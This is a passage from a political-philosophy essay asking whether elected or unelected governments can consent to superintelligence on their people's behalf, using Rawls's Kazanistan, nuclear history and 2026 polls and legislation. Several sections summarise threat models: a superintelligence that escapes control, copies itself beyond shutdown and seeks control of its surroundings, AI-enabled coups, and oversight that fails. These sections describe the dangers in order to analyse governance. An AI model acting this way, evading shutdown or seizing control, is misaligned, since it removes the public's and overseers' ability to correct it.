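| Coastal GasLink | Elected councils: yes. Hereditary chiefs: no | Largely | The councils could refuse a deal, but the chiefs could not stop the pipeline | Partly, through a new route and negotiations |
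| Target Malaria | Villages and national agencies: yes. The ministry, later: no | Unclear for the villages | Apparently, before the release | The ministry gave no clear reasons |

Juda was unelected, but his consent would have been just as worthless if the islanders had elected him the week before, because he would have faced the same navy with the same misleading information. The islanders could not vote for the elected government that wanted their island, and a vote could have helped them only by giving them power over that government.

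Even so, people who are well informed may still refuse. Like the farmers in Kazanistan, the hereditary chiefs understood what was proposed, in their case a pipeline, and still refused it. In both cases, supporters could point to other bodies that had agreed. A government that chooses which representatives to ask can often find some who will agree, without lying to any of them.

### Where the comparison with a state stops

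In all three cases, outsiders wanted something from a community, and the community's leaders answered. The Declaration protects indigenous peoples mainly against the states that govern them. Kazanistan's rulers, by contrast, would be agreeing on behalf of the people whom their decision endangered. The farmers, the Christians and the hill people resemble the Wet'suwet'en, while the rulers resemble the governments of Canada and British Columbia. If the hill people are indigenous, they could invoke Article 32 against a plan to cover their valleys with data centres, and the rulers' signature would not count as the hill people's consent. Free, prior and informed consent therefore helps the groups that refused more than it helps the rulers who overruled them.

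The reason for the rule does not extend to states either. Governments took land and self-rule from indigenous peoples without asking, and often replaced their institutions. Respecting a people's own procedures is partly a remedy for that. It would be strange to use the same remedy to strengthen a government that already has an army and police, and whose subjects cannot remove it. Articles 1 and 2 of the Declaration also give indigenous individuals the same human rights as other people, so even a traditional chief may not silence members who disagree.

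The size of the community also matters. All of Bikini could hear Wyatt and talk to Juda the same afternoon. A chief who lives among 167 people has to face them after he decides, while a ruler of ten million can avoid nearly everyone he overrules. Small communities may therefore be able to hold an unelected leader to account in ways that a state cannot, although this did not help the Bikinians against a foreign navy.

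Finally, the people in these cases could appeal to someone above the authorities who decided. The Bikinians sued the United States in its own courts and persuaded it to survey their atoll. Even the Wet'suwet'en chiefs, who lost, could make their case to a judge whom neither they nor the company had appointed. If Kazanistan's rulers agreed to lift a ban on superintelligence, the farmers could appeal only to judges of the same state.

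## What makes superintelligence harder to consent to than other technologies

The people of Bikini agreed to leave their atoll in 1946 without knowing the facts, but they survived and later sued in American courts. Scientists could eventually measure the harm, and most of the world was beyond its reach. A government that asks its people to accept superintelligence, whether or not they elected it, may be unable to promise that they will survive, that any harm will be measurable and limited, or that courts will still exist to hear their complaints.

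### Nobody can describe what people would be agreeing to

In the invented case, Kazanistan's rulers sent the seven councils a risk report. Even an honest report would have large gaps, because an automated training process, not an engineer, sets the billions of numbers that determine a modern AI system's behaviour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can be sure why such a system chose what it did, or what it would do in conditions it never met in training. Rawls requires officials to justify the rulers' decision when asked. Kazanistan's officials could explain why the rulers signed, but not what the system would do afterwards.

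The councils could ask for the odds instead. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and collect several individual estimates. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, a 2024 interview with a computer scientist who studies whether anyone could control advanced AI, widens the range.

| Who gave the estimate | What might happen | Chance |
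|---|---|---|
| 38 per cent of those surveyed at leading AI conferences in 2023 | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task | At least 10 per cent |
| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20 per cent |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | A catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation | 10 to 25 per cent |
| Engineers who build AI, by Fridman's account | AGI kills everyone | 1 to 20 per cent |
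| Roman Yampolskiy | AGI eventually destroys human civilisation | More than 99.99 per cent |

These people were not all estimating the same thing, since a catastrophe could leave most of humanity alive. They also had no past cases to count, as an insurer does with house fires. The spread of estimates matters more to the farmers than any single figure. In a country of ten million, a 1 per cent chance that everybody dies means 100,000 expected deaths, and a 20 per cent chance means two million. Yampolskiy's figure leaves fewer than a thousand expected survivors. A government could accurately quote whichever expert suited it.

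Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can give informed consent to superintelligence. A LessWrong post, *Top 10 most compelling arguments against superintelligent AI*, quotes his reasoning that people must comprehend what they are consenting to, and that because nobody can explain or predict these systems, consent is impossible "by definition". His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) offers a proof that nobody can predict them. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

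Yampolskiy's proof is not enough to support his conclusion. A chess beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical forecasts may do better than chance. The people who most fear superintelligence also make such forecasts. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they think nobody can foresee exactly what a system that escaped control would do, yet most of them expect that humanity would not survive it. If they can reasonably forecast the outcome without knowing the details, other people could in principle consent to a gamble without knowing them.

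Many patients would make a similar choice if offered a treatment that works better than its rivals although nobody knows why. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) discusses this case in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He points out that researchers can measure the treatment's results in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. The farmers have no such trials, because the engineers tested only weaker systems. Unpredictability alone does not rule out consent, but nobody can yet estimate the odds reliably enough to tell the farmers what gamble they would be taking.

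Better research might change that. It would not satisfy Yampolskiy. In a later version of his paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that engineers can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that this is not good enough when humanity's existence is at stake. But a patient can validly consent to an operation that is not completely safe. Whether the remaining danger is too great is a separate question from whether people understand it.

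This ignorance hinders both elected and unelected governments, because a parliament has to rely on the same engineers. But unelected governments can more easily hide what their engineers do know. They may say that publishing the details would help enemies or criminals, and sometimes this will be true. For military secrets, Lazar says a government should explain its decisions to the public's democratic representatives in a secure setting. Kazanistan's rulers could brief the seven councils in the same way, but a farmers' delegate who learned of a one-in-ten risk could not then ask the farmers what they thought of it.

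### No later chance to object

People failed to foresee the effects of many earlier technologies. In an April 2026 interview published by The Singju Post, Yampolskiy gives the example of Facebook, which began as a way for students to find dates and, in his view, went on to destroy democracy. Even if he is right, users could leave Facebook and governments could regulate it. He told Fridman that if a hacker breaks into your bank account, you get a new card and move on, but with a danger to humanity's existence "you only get one chance". His argument about consent depends on there being no second chance as much as it depends on unpredictability.

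Yampolskiy does not think anyone could switch off a superintelligence that had escaped control. A LessWrong post about him quotes his comparison with computer viruses and the Bitcoin network, which run on so many machines that nobody can shut them down. A superintelligence could also copy itself and anticipate its opponents. Another essay on the forum, *On visions of a good future for humanity*, adds that a system would have a motive to take control, because controlling its surroundings makes almost any goal easier to achieve. One reader of the post objected that a system able to kill us would not necessarily want to. That is a fair objection to Yampolskiy's confidence, but people who consented in the hope that the system would be kind would still have no remedy if it was not.

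Rawls assumes that a remedy will be available. Dissenters may renew their protest, and Kazanistan has changed its consultation hierarchy from time to time to make it more sensitive to people's needs. Wenar's test likewise requires that the owners of a resource be able to stop its sale. Lazar compares political authorisation to personal consent, which people can withdraw, so everyone needs to know whether it is still in force. After a superintelligence had taken control, the farmers could withdraw their authorisation, but doing so would have no effect.

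Consent to something irreversible can still be valid. A patient can agree to an amputation that cannot be undone, and she can still make every other decision in her life. John Stuart Mill discussed a different kind of case in *On Liberty* (1859), a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill generally opposed interfering with people's choices about their own lives, out of regard for their liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill concluded that freedom cannot require that a man "should be free not to be free".

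Similarly, Kazanistan's rulers have the authority to decide for the people because they will keep consulting them. If they use that authority to create something that may end all consultation, they undermine the reason they have it. The comparison is imperfect, because the man in Mill's example who sells himself into slavery is certain to lose his freedom, while the people of Kazanistan would only be risking theirs. But Kazanistan's case is worse in another respect, because the rulers would be risking other people's freedom, whereas Mill's man gives up his own.

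Peoples sometimes end their own institutions legitimately. In August 1990 East Germany's freely elected parliament voted to join West Germany, and the East German state ceased to exist that October. But its citizens kept a say in their government, since they could vote in the larger country's elections that December.

Rawls did not discuss whether a decent government may risk ending the consultation procedure, but he did say that it may pursue the country's goals only within the limits the procedure sets. On a narrow reading, the rulers satisfy this if they complete every step before they sign an agreement, whatever it contains. But Rawls also calls the procedure the institutional basis for protecting members' rights and duties (p. 71), and a decision that destroys that basis hardly respects its limits. His remarks on territory support a stricter reading. He describes a people's land as an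 asset that must be able to support them "in perpetuity" (p. 8), with the government as the agent responsible for it. An agent with that duty has little justification for gambling the whole asset. The government may risk the country's institutions in a war of self-defence, but the aim there is to save them.

A government could answer that it would ask for consent in stages and stop if anything went wrong. Scher and colleagues describe a treaty that would make this easier. It would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ basic calculations, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and leave smaller projects alone, and its members could revise these limits. Kazanistan's councils could then consider each increase separately, with evidence from the one before, which is much better than approving everything with a single signature. But AI may advance too quickly for this to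 work. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems can do AI research, they might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years, and in the invented case the councils took six months to reach one answer.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) explains why people cannot rely on supervising a superintelligence after they consent to it. Democracies already hand power to unelected bodies such as central banks, which works because legislatures can watch them, judge their results and take the power back. A superintelligence would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. Rost finds that, for an AI system with a limited role in government, safeguards that normally work independently would fail together because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system.

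Rost also discusses fiduciary theory, which would suit Kazanistan if not for superintelligence. It treats a government like a trustee, whose power comes from a duty to the people it serves. The people need not have chosen their trustee, but the trustee must act in their interest and they must be able to end the arrangement. An unelected government that consulted its people well might come close to meeting these conditions, but it could not do so while handing power to something nobody could remove.

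Elected governments are no better placed to consent to superintelligence, and they lose more of their usual advantage because voters may be unable to reverse the decision. Voters who regret a tax can elect a government that repeals it, but a superintelligence could remain after they dismissed the ministers who allowed it, or could kill the voters before they had the chance.

### A one-in-ten chance of death

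Suppose that scientists come to agree and Kazanistan's report contains one reliable figure. There is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence will kill all ten million people in the country and a 90 per cent chance that it will kill nobody. That amounts to a million expected deaths. The four councils that agreed to lift the ban represent 4.3 million people, so they accepted 430,000 expected deaths among their own members and 570,000 among the members of the three councils that refused.

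The pensioners agreed because they hoped for better medicine, so the lives it might save should be counted too. If superintelligence would save an expected 20,000 lives a year, it would take fifty years for the lives saved to equal the million expected deaths. Each further year of the ban would therefore lose 20,000 lives, but a year's research that cut the danger from 10 per cent to 9.8 per cent would save about as many. Even a government that considered only the number of lives saved should wait as long as research was reducing the danger by more than 0.2 percentage points a year.

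Rawls treats the rights on his short list as conditions of any system of cooperation, and a government may not trade them for benefits. They include the right to life, which covers security. If Kazanistan's rulers proposed to draw lots and shoot one citizen in ten in return for great wealth for the others, no amount of consultation would make the plan decent. Yet the lottery would also kill a million people and give each person the same one-in-ten chance of dying.

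The rulers would intend the deaths in the lottery, whereas they sincerely hope that superintelligence will kill nobody. That is a good reason to think better of them, but it does little to help the farmer, who is in the same danger. The lottery would also leave nine million survivors and a country, while a superintelligence might leave no one.

All governments expose people to some risk of death by building roads, dams and power stations, so the right to life cannot forbid every risk, and the size of the risk has to matter. Scher and colleagues point out that governments impose strict precautions on the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than 10 per cent and would kill millions of times fewer people. A majority can reasonably accept small risks for everyone, because people need some kind of power and roads, and the government can take precautions, compensate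 victims and close a plant that proves unsafe. It does not follow that a majority can accept a risk hundreds of times greater from something the country can do without.

A majority can also accept large dangers for its own members. The right to life does not stop people from volunteering for risky expeditions or medical trials. The 4.3 million could go ahead if a superintelligence threatened only those who had agreed to it, but nobody can confine the danger to volunteers, so their choice decides what happens to everyone else. Even if only the hill people had refused, the other 9.5 million would be imposing 50,000 expected deaths on people who had said no, and the children would have had no say.

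Someone who favours lifting the ban could reply that refusal also decides for other people. A pensioner with an incurable disease may die because the farmers were afraid. That is a real harm, and a decent government would owe him an answer. Part of the answer is that a ban on superintelligence need not cover all AI. Scher and colleagues would keep current systems in use, and Yampolskiy, as the LessWrong post quotes him, recommends narrow AI tools for specific problems, such as curing breast cancer. Kazanistan can also lift the ban later, when the danger is smaller.

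None of this depends on how a country chooses its rulers, because winning an election doesn't give a party the right to risk the lives of the people who voted against it.

### People outside the country

Even if every person in Kazanistan agreed, a superintelligence built there would endanger the rest of the world's eight billion people. For each expected death in Kazanistan, there would be about 800 abroad. Kazanistan's rulers cannot consent for people in other countries, just as Juda could not consent for the people of Rongelap, whom the fallout from Bikini reached.

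Lazar makes the general point while discussing consent to digital platforms. A company can use the data one person shares to draw conclusions about other people who never agreed to share theirs. Lazar doubts that such consent is morally effective, because we "lack authority to sign others up to suffer the costs". If that is a problem for consent to a social media account, it is a much larger one for consent to a decision that could kill strangers.

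The danger to outsiders also bears on Rawls's first criterion for a decent society, that it must have no aggressive aims. Rulers who want superintelligence for medicine have no such aims, but the criterion also requires respect for other societies' independence, and a system that might take over every important decision in the world could end that independence. In the passage on territory, Rawls adds that a people that has neglected its land may not make up for this by conquest or by moving into another people's territory without its consent. He expects a people to bear the burdens of its own choices, and by the same reasoning it may not impose those burdens on others unless they agree.

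Countries impose danger on their neighbours without asking, for example through air pollution and nuclear power stations. They usually defend this by pointing out that the danger is small, that their neighbours do the same, or that a treaty regulates it. A country that built superintelligence alone could use none of these defences if the chance of catastrophe were anywhere near 10 per cent.

All peoples could decide together, but each government would speak for its own population, so people whose rulers never consult them would still have no voice. Realistic proposals give the decision to far fewer governments. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would start with an Executive Council of the United States and China, because any agreement depends on them, though the council could expand later. Its purpose is to stop superintelligence, and a small council can do that quickly. But if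 the same two governments, one elected and one not, also decided when to lift the prohibition, they would be accepting the danger for everyone, including the more than three-quarters of the world's people who live in neither country.

A democracy has no more authority over foreigners than Kazanistan has. Even an American president who won every vote in the country would not have been chosen by Kenyans. This limit applies equally to all governments, and better consultation at home cannot remove it.

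### Rulers who no longer need their subjects

The other difficulty is that superintelligence, if it works as its builders intend, could remove one of the reasons rulers consult their people. Rulers listen partly because they need people's taxes, labour and military service, as Wiens argued about oil states. Kazanistan allows non-Muslims to hold high command in the army to strengthen their loyalty. A government with machines for soldiers would not have that reason. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he expects AI to take all jobs, not just 10 per cent of them. If that happened, farmers could no longer put pressure on rulers by refusing to bring in the harvest.

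*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to the seizure of power. Someone who wants to take over a country has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove the need to persuade anyone. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, if someone has secretly made them loyal, or if only a few people have access to the most powerful ones. Kazanistan's rulers are already in power, so they would not need a coup and could just stop answering the councils.

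*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. Economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and citizens. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want, and people have fewer ways to make them care. Each step may look sensible. A ministry might save money by replacing its clerks, then its inspectors, then its police, until nobody is left inside the government who could object to an order.

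This threatens the terms on which the councils gave their answers. In the invented case, the rulers guaranteed an income to factory workers who lost their jobs and gave the Christians seats on a board that would control police use of the system. Rawls's sixth guideline requires fair and explicit terms like these. But the rulers made these promises when the workers could still strike. Once the technology had replaced them, the workers would no longer be able to strike to make the rulers keep the income guarantee.

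The rulers would also have a conflict of interest when they weighed the councils' views. A trustee who would gain personally from a sale should not be the one to approve it, and rulers would gain a great deal from a superintelligence that freed them from depending on their subjects. Even honest rulers could find the arguments for lifting the ban somewhat more convincing than they should.

A defender of Rawls can point out that decent rulers consult people because their idea of the common good requires it, and Rawls assumes that they do not enjoy power for its own sake. Such rulers would keep consulting people even if they no longer needed their labour. But the people would then depend entirely on the character of their rulers and whoever succeeded them. Scher and colleagues warn that AI could support mass surveillance, propaganda and police oppression, which would help a worse successor to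 stay in power.

Elected governments face this difficulty too. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists the concentration of power in a few corporations among the things most people do not want from AI, and a president with an army of obedient machines could ignore an election result. But voters in a democracy have a formal power to remove their rulers, and courts and rival parties have their own reasons to defend that power. Kazanistan's farmers have only their council and their usefulness to their rulers, so the difficulty is greater for unelected governments. Unelected rulers could reduce it before asking for consent by giving the councils a legal power to halt the system and keeping the army and police in human hands. That would mean sharing the power to decide, which Rawls never asked of them.

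## Whether elections supply the missing consent

Kazanistan's rulers could overrule the farmers because nobody could stop them or vote them out. Voters in a democracy can remove their government, and the case for democratic authorization depends heavily on that power. But no government has asked its voters whether anyone should build superintelligence, so elected governments also have to explain where their permission comes from.

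### What an election authorizes

Voters choose people to govern for a few years, and nobody can list in advance the decisions those people will make. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just sent him to Parliament, that he owed them his judgement and would not sacrifice it to their opinions. He went on to support freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants opposed. In 1780 he saw that he would lose and withdrew from the election. Bristol's voters had never agreed to freer trade, but they had agreed to let Burke decide, and they later took that permission back.

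An election also covers many questions at once, which can hide what people think about any one of them. Suppose in an invented country the Progress Party promises to lift a ban on superintelligence, cut taxes and build a railway, while the Caution Party opposes all three. Each voter cares equally about the three questions and votes for the party they agree with on more of them.

| Share of voters | Lift the ban? | Cut taxes? | Build the railway? | Votes for |
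|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Yes | Yes | No | Progress |
| 20 per cent | Yes | No | Yes | Progress |
| 20 per cent | No | Yes | Yes | Progress |
| 40 per cent | No | No | No | Caution |

The Progress Party wins with 60 per cent of the vote, although 60 per cent of voters oppose each of its three promises. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, who studied political parties around 1900. In reality, a voter who thought superintelligence might kill her would probably care more about the ban than the railway. But she could vote on that basis only if she knew before the election that the question would come up.

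Democratic authorization for superintelligence could therefore mean any of three things:

- **An ordinary mandate.** A government that won a fair election may do whatever the constitution allows until voters remove it.
- **A specific law.** The elected legislature must debate superintelligence in public and pass a law permitting it.
- **A direct decision.** Citizens must decide the question themselves in a referendum, or a citizens' assembly chosen by lot must decide it for them.

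### Six ministers and a bomb

The British government that decided to build an atomic bomb had an ordinary electoral mandate. Voters elected Clement Attlee's Labour government on 5 July 1945, eleven days before the first atomic explosion, so hardly any of them could have known that such a weapon was possible. On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers met in secret and decided to build one. Attlee did not consult the full cabinet or invite the two senior economic ministers, who had objected to the cost at an earlier meeting. Parliament learned of the decision on 12 May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned atomic weapons in a brief answer to an arranged question. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, describes these events in *Independence and Deterrence* (1974).

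A defender of Attlee can say that voters expect a government to defend the country and keep some military secrets, and that they could judge him at the next election. But voters could not judge his decision to build the bomb when they barely knew about it, and the election gave them no way to reverse it. In October 1951 they replaced Labour with Winston Churchill's Conservatives. Churchill was surprised to find that Labour had spent around £100 million on the bomb without telling Parliament, but he continued the programme, and Britain tested its first bomb a year later.

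Kazanistan's rulers consulted seven councils and answered their objections, so they involved their people far more than Attlee did. If consultation like this cannot amount to consent without a vote, it is hard to see how an election alone can, at least when the decision is this grave and the voters had no idea it was coming.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl took up this problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He called the main rival to democracy "guardianship", the idea, as old as Plato, that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Nuclear strategy seems to call for guardians because it is technical, secret and dangerous, but Dahl replied that it also requires moral judgements, such as whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war, and that physicists and generals are no better at these than other people. Experts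 also have no special authority to say how much risk is worth taking. An engineer might be able to tell Kazanistan's farmers that the chance of losing control of a superintelligence is one in ten, but is no more qualified than they are to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

Dahl distinguished delegating authority, which citizens can take back, from giving it away, and he thought Americans had in practice given away control of nuclear weapons. On his account, a country can have free elections and still be ruled by guardians on the question that matters most.

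### A specific law

Parliament has sometimes done much better. In February 2015 it voted to let British clinics create embryos with DNA from three people, so that mothers would not pass on certain inherited diseases. The regulator had already commissioned several scientific reviews and consulted the public. Opponents, including some churches, made their case openly. The House of Commons approved the change by 382 votes to 128, and each member's vote is public. Clinics still need the regulator's approval for each patient.

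Such a law addresses several complaints about the bomb. Voters know what their representatives are about to decide, can press them beforehand, and can punish them afterwards for a particular vote. But legislators can still misjudge what their voters want, as Austria's did in 1978.

In 1978 Austrian voters rejected a nuclear power station that their elected representatives had authorized after an open debate. The station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was the country's first and had already been built. In July the governing Socialists passed a law allowing it to start operating, and parliament put that law to a referendum on 5 November. About 50.5 per cent voted against it, a margin of roughly 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The plant never opened, and in December parliament unanimously banned nuclear power stations.

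Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost the referendum, so some people who had nothing against the reactor probably voted no to get rid of him. Austrians rejected the reactor, but Kreisky stayed, and six months later they gave him the largest majority of his career. This is good evidence that a general election cannot show what voters think about a particular technology.

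### A direct decision

Turnout in the Zwentendorf vote was only about 64 per cent, so fewer than a third of those entitled to vote rejected the plant. If some 15,000 people had changed their minds, the plant would have opened, and it would be strange to call such a narrow approval "strong public buy-in". The refusal also protected Austrians less than they might have hoped, because Czechoslovakia opened a nuclear power station near their border in 1985.

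Voters can also knowingly leave a grave decision to their representatives. In 1962 Swiss men, then the only people allowed to vote in federal referendums, rejected a ban on nuclear weapons. In 1963 about 62 per cent of those voting rejected a proposal that would have reserved any decision to acquire such weapons for the voters. Switzerland never built any. A government that won a similar vote on superintelligence would have a much better claim to decide than Attlee had.

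A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but does little to help them understand the question. Members of a citizens' assembly have months to study the subject, but nobody else has a vote. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl suggested that perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens study one issue for about a year and announce their conclusions. Ireland later combined an assembly with a referendum. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair studied the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to repeal it. This combination is probably the best available model for a decision about superintelligence. Zeguo, the Chinese township, showed on a small scale that randomly chosen people can judge technical proposals sensibly.

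AI may make referendums less reliable. David Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) describes political groups using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. In a referendum on superintelligence, the companies that wanted voters to approve it would own some of the most persuasive tools available to either side.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The Statement on Superintelligence appeared alongside a survey of 2,000 American adults. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent of respondents wanted developers to wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable, or never to build it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent said never and 34 per cent would wait. Only 5 per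 cent supported fast, unregulated development.

The institute wanted a ban and commissioned the survey to support one. Its president, Max Tegmark, used the 5 per cent figure in Hardin's announcement to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Some of the other 95 per cent may have been unsure, or wanted a fast but regulated race. Still, independent surveys also show concern about the pace of AI in general. In February 2026, 63 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent said too slowly.

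The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In another survey, closer to the midterm elections, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

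These polls don't authorize anything, but they make it very hard to claim that Americans have tacitly agreed. Like Kazanistan's farmers, people who tell pollsters they want development to slow down or stop are not silent.

Two other answers in these surveys complicate the case for elections. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second. Many people would apparently accept some decisions by experts like Dahl's guardians, provided the experts do not work for AI companies. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 per cent said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, and the power to replace one party with the other is worth less to voters who trust neither.

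Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would forbid superintelligence instead of permitting it, and would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to twenty years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

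The bill is broader and stricter than the Statement. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, whereas the Statement covers systems that far outperform everyone. Their summary also contains no condition about public buy-in. A later Congress could repeal the ban by an ordinary vote, so under American law representatives would decide whether to lift it.

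On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation, with outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. On 3 December the administration and the companies set the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding and reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January.

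The accord may make the companies' work safer, but it does not give them the public's permission. Congress did not vote on it, and its signatories are companies that want to build the technology. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". He had already said that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). If a ballot used the term in his sense, a voter who liked using a chatbot for her taxes might approve "super intelligence" without realising that the question concerned machines that could outperform all of humanity.

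In November 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, unanimously passed an ordinance banning anyone from distributing or deploying superintelligence in the city. The mayor, Kerry Thomson, vetoed it two weeks later, citing doubts about enforcement, legal authority, privacy and the local economy (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). The same voters had elected both the council and the mayor, so winning an election did not settle which of them spoke for the city.

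No national electorate has authorized superintelligence by a specific law or a direct decision, so if voters have consented at all, they did so only through the ordinary mandate they give a government by electing it. Americans elected Trump in 2024 on a platform that promised to support AI development. He has since said that he wants to win the AI race, and his government has let the companies continue. But the platform did not mention superintelligence, and the polls suggest that most Americans would have objected if it had. A government can fairly say that such a mandate gives it the legal power to let the companies continue, but it would be a stretch to say that the voters agreed to superintelligence.

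One reader of Mowshowitz's essay on the Statement objected that no technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, has ever met the Statement's conditions. That is probably true, but people could usually refuse those technologies or regulate them later, and they could not count on doing either with a superintelligence.

### What philosophers and companies have argued about AI

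The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that much of AI does not need public authorization, that existing institutions already govern it, and that participation takes time that not everyone has. Those who take part may also neglect those who are absent. He would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions more democratic.

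This is a sensible reply to calls for a citizens' assembly on every new chatbot, and it fits the specific-law reading well, since a law usually depends on a good agency to enforce it. Himmelreich's first argument is much weaker when applied to superintelligence. Nobody needs a country's permission to sell software that people can ignore, but a developer who exposes everyone in the country to a serious risk of death is exercising a kind of power that normally needs public authorization.

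Eva Erman and Markus Furendal come closer to demanding consent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), they object that discussions of AI governance concentrate on good outcomes and neglect procedure. They assume that AI governance is global and that political legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy, and they conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI falls short. In another article that year, they argue that technology companies can improve transparency and accountability but lack the right kind of authority to make governance democratic. The White House accord has this limitation, because auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises but cannot supply the public's permission.

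Erman and Furendal's argument also counts against a single democracy that decides alone, even by referendum, because the rest of the world would have no vote.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the best-known case for trusting democracies in particular. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would have the military strength to deter them, and could offer other countries a share of the benefits if they supported its aims. Amodei's reasons are that AI will not automatically favour democracy and that authoritarian governments could use it for surveillance, propaganda and conquest.

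If somebody is certain to build superintelligence, it matters a great deal who does it first, and Amodei is right that people have less to fear from a government they can criticise. But people can prefer one holder of a dangerous power to another without agreeing that anyone should have it. A family might prefer that a careful neighbour, rather than a reckless one, kept explosives next door, and still want neither to do so. Amodei's position has become more cautious. Basu calls him the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, and reports that he signed the White House accord but described it as only "a start".

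Kazanistan also does not clearly fit Amodei's division of the world into democracies and their authoritarian rivals. He fears aggressive and repressive states, and a decent people is neither. Rawls would call these outlaw states and would expect a coalition against them to include decent peoples as equals. The coalition might have practical reasons to keep its most dangerous technology from a government that no voter can remove, but it could not claim that its members' elections gave it the Kazanistani farmers' consent.

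### Whether this is a double standard

Anyone who thinks an elected government can consent for its people, but Kazanistan's rulers cannot, needs to explain the difference. Kazanistan's rulers heard from their people through councils before signing, whereas the British government did not consult its public in 1947. Americans have had a lively public argument about superintelligence, but their government has never formally asked them for an answer. Judged only by whether people were heard on the particular decision, the decent state does better.

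Even when nobody votes on superintelligence itself, elections give a government a reason to listen to voters before it does anything irreversible, though voting it out afterwards may be useless. They also give opposition politicians a reason to find out what the government is hiding. In September 2026, five weeks before the midterms, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. In Kazanistan, a farmer who suspected that the rulers had classified the worst part of the risk report would have to rely on those rulers to tell her. Elections also give each person an equal share in choosing who decides, which consultation through councils does not.

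These are good reasons to prefer an elected government, and to trust the answer if it asks its people whether they consent to superintelligence, but they do not show that the people have consented.

The charge of a double standard is therefore fair against anyone who treats an election victory as permission to build superintelligence, but not against someone who asks every government to put the decision to its own people, with full information and equal votes, and to accept the result. A defender of Rawls might object that equal votes are a liberal demand, which liberal peoples should not impose on Kazanistan. But other countries would not make equal votes a condition of respect or back the demand with sanctions. They would only decline to describe the rulers' signature as the people's consent, and they would have to do the same with an American president's signature.

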